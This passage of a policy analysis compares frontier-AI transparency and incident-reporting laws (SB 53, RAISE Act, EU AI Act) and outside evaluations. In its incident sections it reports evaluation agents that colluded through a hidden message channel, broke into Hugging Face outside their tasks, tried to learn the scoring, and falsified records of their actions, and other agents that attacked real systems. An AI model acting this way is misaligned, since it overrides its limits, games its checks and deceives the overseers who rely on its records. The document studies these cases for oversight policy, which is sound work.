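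A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so an automatic check that refers the user to a helpline and keeps no record intrudes very little. The company intrudes more when it stores the alert, shows the conversation to an employee or sends it to the police. *Bill C-34* (Department of Justice, 2026), the government's statement on the bill and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists protection from unreasonable searches, freedom of expression and equality among the rights the bill may affect.

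Warning the police may affect groups unequally, because software or a reviewer may mistake slang, song lyrics or religious language for a threat, and some groups use such language more than others. A police visit is also more dangerous for some people, such as someone having a psychotic episode. A mental health team could make the first visit in such cases. The Commission would need to know how many reports proved unfounded, and whom they concerned, to tell whether errors affect particular groups more. The bill would require companies to disclose the number of reports but not their outcomes, which companies could learn only if the police told them.

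People may also stop confiding in chatbots, including those whom a conversation might have calmed. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made this argument about therapy, warning that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts. There is some evidence for his view. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced duties to warn at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5% (*Doing Their Duty*, 2014). States differ in many other ways that affect murder rates, and therapy can prevent violence in ways a chatbot may not. But the study is a reason not to assume that more reporting must save lives.

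OpenAI already monitors conversations and reports some users to the police, so complete privacy is no longer the alternative to reporting. Users who don't know the rule for reporting may fear that sharing any dark thought will bring the police. A public rule that limits reports to serious danger to life could reassure most of them. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for openness about these practices instead of a duty to report. Companies could publish the general rule and the number of reports but keep the phrases that trigger an alert secret.

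Some users will want more privacy than any such rule allows, and they can run an open-weight model on their own computers. No company will then be able to warn the police if one of them is planning a shooting, and the model may never suggest a helpline to a user who is suicidal.

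## What must developers of the most capable models publish, and who checks it?

The laws written for frontier models target disasters much larger than the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, defines the "catastrophic risk" it covers as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

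This definition excludes the fraudster's fake bank messages, however many people he robs, because each theft is a small, separate incident and he directs the model himself. It also excludes the hospital's ranking model.

### How the Californian duty works

A company's duties under SB 53 depend on two thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later adjustments to the model. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and running at 40% of capacity, would take about 29 days to perform that many. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

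Large frontier developers have four main duties:

1. They write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. It has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
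2. When they release a new frontier model, or before, they publish a report on it. This covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
3. They send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The default is every three months, but a company can set another reasonable schedule.
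4. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaching any of these duties, including by breaking a promise in its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. They also must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

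The third duty covers companies' internal use of their models, which the public never sees. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a reader of the published reports may know nothing about the most capable model a company is running.

Nobody in the state government has to approve a framework or test a model. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skips the test and claims to have done it. The company could owe up to $2 million for breaking its framework and making a false statement, but only if the attorney general finds out that it skipped the test.

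### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union regulates general-purpose models through the AI Act, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
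|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Broadly the same large developers | All developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable, presumed to be those above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A summary of the training data and, under the code, summaries of safety documents where these help to manage risk |
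| What only the regulator receives | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Incident reports | Technical documentation on request and, under the code, the full safety framework and model reports |
| Who checks | No compulsory audit or routine inspection | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, which can demand documents and evaluate a model itself |
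| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California relies more on the public to check developers, while the EU relies more on its regulator. Californians can read a company's framework, but the state receives little beyond that. The European Commission can obtain far more detail, most of which the public will never read.

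The thresholds also differ by a factor of ten. The cluster of 100,000 chips would pass the European threshold in about three days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with foreign rules, notes that governments agree on the broad outline of frontier regulation but not on key definitions and scope. Such details have often held up legislation.

Any threshold based on computing power can also go out of date. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a third of the computing, one that would once have needed 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations will fall below California's threshold without being any safer. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

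### A vague promise is easy to keep

The main weakness of SB 53 is that developers choose what to promise, which gives them a reason to make vague promises. One company might promise "appropriate testing" before each release. Another might promise to give outside evaluators four weeks with the model, and to hold it back if it helps a beginner plan a biological attack. If both release a model after one week of testing, the second company has broken its framework and can be fined, while the first can argue that a week was appropriate.

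The law limits this a little. A framework that omits one of the ten topics doesn't comply, and a company that weakens a promise has to explain why in public. But the law sets no minimum standard for any topic. A company also has 30 days to publish a change, so its explanation could appear after it has released a model under the weaker rule.

Singer and colleagues defend the flexibility as a way around their evidence dilemma, because it avoids fixing rules before anyone knows which ones work. For example, a statute written two years ago might have listed tests for a chatbot that answers questions. Those tests would have been little help in predicting that a group of AI agents would break into Hugging Face.

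This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring specific promises. California could let each company choose its tests and still require it to state what result would stop a release, who makes that decision, and how much time outside evaluators get. Those requirements would make sense whatever the models can do. Singer and colleagues think that, in carrying out the law, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

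### What the companies disclose

The best long-running measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published three times. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can be built on.) The researchers list indicators, which are pieces of information a company could disclose, such as the amount of hardware it used in training. They gather what each company has disclosed, score it out of 100, and let the company respond before they publish.

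*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen almost to its initial level.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Material that was already public | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote for the index | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own searches for six | 41 | 95 |

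The scores from the three editions are not directly comparable. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but in 2024 companies could earn points by putting new information in their reports. Companies did so on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These changes could lower the average even if no company became more secretive.

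Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which is probably too much for the new indicators alone to explain. They could explain the smaller falls at Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6).

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose by revealing its methods than a company competing to build the most capable model.

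The index scores companies on disclosure, not safety, so a company that openly described a dangerous model could score well. It also shows that most companies publish the results of many tests, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This gap matters for the reports SB 53 requires, because a model trained on the test questions will score better than it should, and readers can't correct for that.

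California's SB 53 is unlikely to make companies much more transparent overall. Companies in the index were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The law doesn't require them to publish any of these.

### An evaluator inside the company

Someone who reads only what a company publishes can't tell whether it is accurate or what it leaves out. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models, look at the evidence itself to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That speedup matters for safety because models that help to build their successors could improve faster than people can check them.

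Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. The data also included scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's own description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

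METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. On that index, the pace since October 2025 was an estimated 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

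The public evidence is therefore compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR also saw other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this material because it could help other AI developers move faster.

METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know it exists and roughly what it concerns, which is much better than an unmarked omission.

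Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

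METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would probably not apply here, because Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could cover a confident summary of uncertain evidence. An outsider with access could point out the missing uncertainty without having to prove that anyone broke the law.

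In May, METR (2026) also said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

Still, all of this depends on Anthropic's consent. Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Few people are qualified to do these assessments, and the companies they assess often want to hire them.

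### Trade secrets and public checking

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for giving evaluators deep access instead of publishing everything. Some of the relevant information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read it all and publish a reasoned conclusion. Anthropic says a good evaluator must, among other things, have expertise and be independent, meaning that it owns no shares in the company.

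Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this kind of checking can work yet. Accountants can audit a company's books because there are settled rules for keeping them, but no such rules exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may also have learned in training to do well on the tests. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to test that judgement and develop better standards.

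The British Parliament has now run into the same problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but arguing that this was no reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

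Anthropic's concern is legitimate. If the hidden pages explain how to train better models with less computing, publishing them would speed up the race that worries both METR and Byrne. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced its decision. Byrne's request avoids most of this difficulty, because giving a committee a confidential copy would carry much less risk than publication, though the committee could leak it and its members may not know how to interpret training data. A second team of evaluators could also read the same evidence and publish whether it agrees with METR, which would test METR's judgement without revealing anything new about Anthropic's methods.

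California's rules on redaction wouldn't have helped, because they apply only to documents that developers publish to comply with SB 53, and METR's assessment was voluntary. Under those rules, a company can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law has no procedure for the state to inspect that version, although the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

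Outside evaluation is becoming more common even without a statute. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If Cotra is right that standards are lacking, the value of these audits will depend heavily on what the auditors are allowed to publish.

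### Employees who report their employer

An employee may know that a company skipped a test when no outsider does. California has no routine inspections, so employees may be the attorney general's best source of evidence. SB 53 gives some of them special protection.

Suppose an employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities learns that her company released a model without the test it had promised in its framework. She can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish her for reporting this or make her sign a contract that forbids such reports. If it fires her and she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, the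 court can make the company pay her legal fees.

Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous employee reports. An employee who makes a report receives monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter, except for any report that accuses them.

These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who discovers the skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which still covers reports of legal violations. The new protections also don't cover outside evaluators, who aren't employees, or disclosures to journalists. If the company's framework promised only "appropriate testing", the tester may have no clear violation to report. She would then need reasonable cause to believe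 that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public, which is much harder to show than a missing test.

From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year. The reports are exempt from public records requests, which protects the people who make them but also means Californians will have to trust the state to act on what it learns.

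### Three proposals in Congress

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or submit to checks. Three proposals in Congress would go further than California's law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
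- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent verifiers, but requires a developer to obtain approval before it releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet standards that the government sets, and developers would be liable for some of the harm their models do.

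The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problems of California's law, because the government would write the standards and its own staff would see the evidence. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic's models would make as much progress in those 18 months as they would have made in about three years at the earlier rate.

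## Do incident-reporting laws capture serious AI incidents?

Incident reports describe what went wrong despite the precautions planned in a developer's safety framework. California and the EU already require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU, but Californian officials said the event fell below their state's reporting threshold.

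### What a reporting law has to settle

A reporting law has to specify which events count, who must report them, how fast and to whom. It should also specify who investigates and who learns the result. The choice of events matters most, because the other requirements don't apply to events outside the definition. The laws define incidents more narrowly than *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which includes both events that caused harm and near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't).

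| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which events | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident" |
| Who reports | Frontier developers, though only the large ones face a penalty | Large frontier developers | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
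| To whom | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | The state | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible remedies, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, which Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* summarises as death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment. High-risk systems have separate rules. Under the Commission's 2025 draft guidance, their developers would have between 2 and 15 days to report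 (Loring, 2025).

California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If it had run from 21 July, when OpenAI publicly identified the intruders at Hugging Face as its own agents, a report would have been due by 5 August, or by 24 July under a 72-hour limit. A report filed on either date would have come too late to warn Hugging Face during the attack.

### What happened at Hugging Face

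OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to limit their internet access. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The test used tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a channel where they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which started on 11 July. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They recognised that the attack was outside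 their assigned tasks but went ahead anyway.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it the week before OpenAI did, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident".

### The words that excluded it

California said that the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law lists four types of critical safety incident, and each has a condition that is hard to meet (SB 53, AGORA's copy).

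| Type of incident | Decisive condition | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them | It "results in death or bodily injury" | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm must result from a risk on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on that scale |
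| The developer loses control of a frontier model | It must be "causing death or bodily injury" | Control was lost, but there was no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | It shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test designed to elicit deception | Arguable |

The fourth type of incident is the only one that doesn't require harm. Wijk and colleagues found that agents researched how to edit or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, always on a small scale. The test was designed to measure hacking, so it arguably wasn't meant to provoke this deception. OpenAI could respond that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not to escape the company's monitoring.

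The case would then depend on the meaning of "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law doesn't define further. One could argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company without permission show that a far more destructive attack is possible. But a regulator could reasonably reply that this attack didn't make damage of $1 billion any more likely. A company deciding whether it has to report can choose the second reading.

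In September 2025, shortly before passing SB 53, California's legislature amended it so that some types of critical safety incident count only if they cause harm, according to the legislative analysis *SB 53* (2025). The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, now says the governor should have signed Wiener's broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

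SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. The definition in its whistleblower protections, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, also covers theft of a model's parameters that causes only "damage to, or loss of, property". A theft that cost a company $100 million and hurt nobody would therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules but not under the equivalent clause for incident reports.

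New York's shorter deadline won't solve this problem if the state interprets "critical safety incident" as California does. Federal law doesn't solve it either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general American duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks, but neither rule is about how a model behaves.

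### Why Europe received a report

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the AI Act probably didn't apply because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. But *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* (European DIGITAL SME Alliance) points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

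OpenAI's agents also included an unreleased internal model. If that model had carried out the attack alone, the exemption for testing would have been a much stronger defence. This gap is a problem because developers often test their most capable models for months before selling them.

The Act is also unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In another incident, in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers revealed this four months later, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident.

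News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, its agents' takeover of a German wiki. Euractiv wrote that it hadn't, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as confirming that it had. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. The takeover happened in the spring, so any report may have been very late.

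The EU's advantage is that its regulator can ask for more information. The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

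### What the companies disclosed voluntarily

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

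That last finding puts Anthropic's incidents even further outside SB 53 than OpenAI's, because the law's fourth type of incident requires deception. Yet other developers could learn from them to check that a simulated network is cut off before starting a test. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), Meta disclosed a similar escape, and none of these events triggered SB 53.

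OpenAI went further by letting outsiders examine its evidence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigation was still limited. It did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, though the investigators said the report noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. There was so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and the agents were often unreliable. The investigators also acknowledged being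 aware, while drafting, that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

Employees who help outside investigators may also take a risk. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been its contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and had not followed its procedures.

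California's attorney general opened his own investigation in September and issued a subpoena for information. By November the state was suing OpenAI over the break-in (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). The state could compel answers without an incident report, but only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the event public.

### How to repair the definitions

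*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, proposes seven changes to the American and European rules. Two would widen the range of reportable events to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

SB 53 already addresses internal use to some extent, since California's report form must ask whether an incident was associated with it. In July, the main obstacle to reporting under SB 53 was the severity of harm it requires, so extending the law to internal models without also covering near misses would have changed little. In Europe, by contrast, the exemption for testing could exclude an internal incident no matter how serious it was.

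A near-miss rule needs its own threshold. Suppose a developer tests a million agents a month and one in a thousand tries to get past a restriction. If every attempt counted, that developer alone would file 1,000 reports a month, and the few important ones would be hard to find. A more practical rule would require an individual report when an agent enters a system without permission, and monthly totals for attempts that the safeguards blocked.

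Agreeing on what counts as a reportable AI incident may take years. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Constantin quotes the company's proposed definition, which covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because it would include some near misses. But the definition is closely tailored to the Hugging Face case. It would leave out the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which involved no third party, and perhaps the takeover of the German wiki, if no confidential information was at risk.

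### Evidence and investigation

Kara also wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to the company running it. In the RubyGems case, four months passed between the agents' activity and its discovery, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had little left to check. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* describes another proposal, backed by more than 120 organisations, that lists nine categories of evidence, including prompts, permissions and human approvals.

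Keeping records isn't enough if the agents can alter them. Wijk and colleagues found only minor falsified entries, but these suggest that developers should store a copy of the records where the agents can't reach it.

Kara recommends an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither California nor the EU currently requires one. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and allows it to review reports from the public, but doesn't require it to establish the cause. METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible and to judge whether the developer's planned fix would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, but a short first report could give other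 companies the basic facts sooner.

The company would then have to write a plan to fix the failure, and someone would check that the company had carried it out. Kara also proposes sharing the lessons across the industry, which the EU's rules don't routinely require.

Companies that report more incidents take on more legal risk, and a large fine can make it cheaper to stay silent. Kara therefore proposes trials of a safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier suggested protection from liability for the same reason. The Commission already tells developers that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that is weaker than a promise not to punish them. A safe harbour could reduce regulatory fines while leaving victims free to seek compensation. Otherwise, Hugging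 Face might lose its claim against the company whose agents attacked it because that company had reported the incident.

### Would aviation's system work for AI?

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the report. It also gives pilots proof of filing, which can protect them from a penalty for an unintentional violation.

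Sending incident reports to a body other than the regulator would be useful in AI too. An engineer might tell a neutral body about a failed safeguard long before she would tell the attorney general. This arrangement would also help a company that wants to warn others without inviting a lawsuit.

Anonymity is much harder to provide. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report of a confusing runway sign could come from almost any of them. Only a few companies build frontier models. If a report described hundreds of agents attacking a model-sharing platform, removing the word "OpenAI" would not hide which company was involved. Even a vague report would leave few candidates. If there were five developers, an employee who knew her own company wasn't involved would have only four left to consider.

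Competition also makes it harder for companies to be candid. A useful account of a failure may reveal how a company trains its models or what an unreleased model can do, and the rivals most able to exploit that information would be among its readers. A pilot who reports a bad landing approach doesn't reveal secrets of this kind. The pilot has also usually witnessed the event directly, while an AI incident may be recorded somewhere in a million pages of transcripts that belong to the employer.

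Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but found little detail about whether or how they use the agreement. A trusted body may work better for a few rival firms. It would know who reported a problem, investigate in confidence, and tell the other firms only what the weakness is and how to fix it.

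### Who should see the reports?

California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or relevant state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office must also produce an annual summary of anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

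There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A report may describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet, or that other companies share. Industry groups warned California's lawmakers that criminals and foreign adversaries would try to obtain the state's files, which could make people less safe. Companies may also write more openly if they don't expect competitors and claimants' lawyers to read their reports.

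But secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the company or the regulator has done its job. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in comes from the company responsible for it. Kara notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, companies' own disclosures, victims and government evaluators. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study.

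Victims have the strongest claim to information, because they can't repair a breach they don't know about. SB 53's reporting rules don't require the developer or the state to tell them. OpenAI said that by 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models, including cases in which the models had bypassed security controls or may have disrupted a service. A law could require such notices to be sent immediately and the technical lesson to be shared with other developers once this was safe. The public could receive a named summary later, perhaps 90 days after the report, with a longer delay if the weakness had not been fixed.

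California's annual summary will provide much less. It goes to the governor and legislature, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due on January 1. The summary covers only critical safety incidents that the Office has reviewed. Officials have said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, so the summary for 2026 may not count it.

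## What must organisations disclose when AI decides about people, and do they comply?

Hiring software can wrongly reject thousands of people one at a time, and most of them will never learn that software was involved. Incident reports would rarely cover these rejections, so laws on high-stakes uses like this have to deal with routine decisions as well as accidents. These laws also affect far more organisations than laws on frontier models do, because any employer, hospital or council can deploy AI.

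### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman in Lyon applies for a job as a transport planner. The employer's software scores every CV from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads only the top 50. Hers ranks 63rd, partly because she spent three years caring for her father, and she gets a rejection two days later.

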